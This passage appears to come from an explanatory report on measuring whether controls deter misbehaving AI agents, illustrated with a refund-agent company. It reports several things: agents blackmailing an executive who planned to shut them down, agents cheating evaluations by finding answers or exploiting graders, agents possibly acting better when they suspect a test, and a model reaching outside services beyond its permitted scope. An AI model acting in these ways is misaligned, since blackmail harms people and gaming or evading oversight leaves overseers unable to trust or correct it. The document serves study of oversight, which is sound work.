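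A large effect is obvious even in a small sample. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 attacked in every run without an instruction not to attack, and in 3 of 25 runs with one. The true failure rate with the instruction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested workplace controls on a much larger scale. In a scenario that Anthropic designed, an agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail him. Across ten models and 66,600 runs, the agents blackmailed him 38.7% of the time with no control in place. The rate fell to 1.2% when they had a channel for raising concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, and to 0.85% when they also received a compliance bulletin by email.

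Most of the improvement came from giving the agent another way to respond, and the bulletin added only a little. The scenario is artificial, and a refund agent will rarely be in a position to blackmail anyone. Still, a company could not have told which of the two policies mattered more just by reading them.

The same design could test whether an audit log deters agents that know about it. The company could tell only some agents about the log, then compare how often each group splits a large refund to avoid approval.

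### How direct tests can mislead

Agents may behave better when they suspect a test, which might explain some of the newer Anthropic models' restraint in AISI's simulated scenarios. Comparing runs with a control on and off partly guards against this, since the agent may be equally suspicious in both. But if suspicion alone keeps the agent from cheating, the control will appear to do nothing, and the company might remove a safeguard it needs in real use.

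Agents can also cheat on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own evaluations and found agents that had obtained the solutions or exploited the grading. A high score may show only that the agent found the answers, so testers have to check what the agent did as well as its score.

Software usually does that reading, and it misses things. In cybersecurity tests by UK AISI, the British institute that investigated the July incident, an AI monitor checked each run for actions outside the permitted scope. AISI treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. The difference between the two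 OpenAI models could be chance, so it is not a good basis for a buyer to choose between them.

A flawed test can exaggerate the danger too. In one of AISI's cases, a configuration error had made the task impossible to complete normally. The model kept looking for another way to complete it and eventually contacted internet services outside AISI's systems. The model really did this, but an agent that can finish its task has less reason to behave this way.

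Scenarios may also differ from the work the agent will do. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents the refund company from checking whether any of the 25 scenarios resemble a refund request. The company can write its own scenarios from past disputes, but it also needs real supervisors in the test. Ortiz approves refunds in two seconds, so a simulated supervisor who considers every request carefully would make the approval rule look much more effective than it is.

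Rare harms remain expensive to measure. The company would need about 470,000 runs of each version, costing roughly $470,000 in total, to show that a control halves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. For harms this rare, removing the agent's access to the data is more practical than measuring how often the agent misuses it.

Test results also go out of date quickly. The five newest models on Gray Swan's tracker are dated between November 10 and November 18, 2026. Even AIUC-1's quarterly tests can fall behind, because a company that edits its prompt every week will make about 13 changes between rounds. The company could rerun a few hundred scenarios after each change, before the new version reaches shoppers, and give its customers the latest result with the date and the model and prompt versions.
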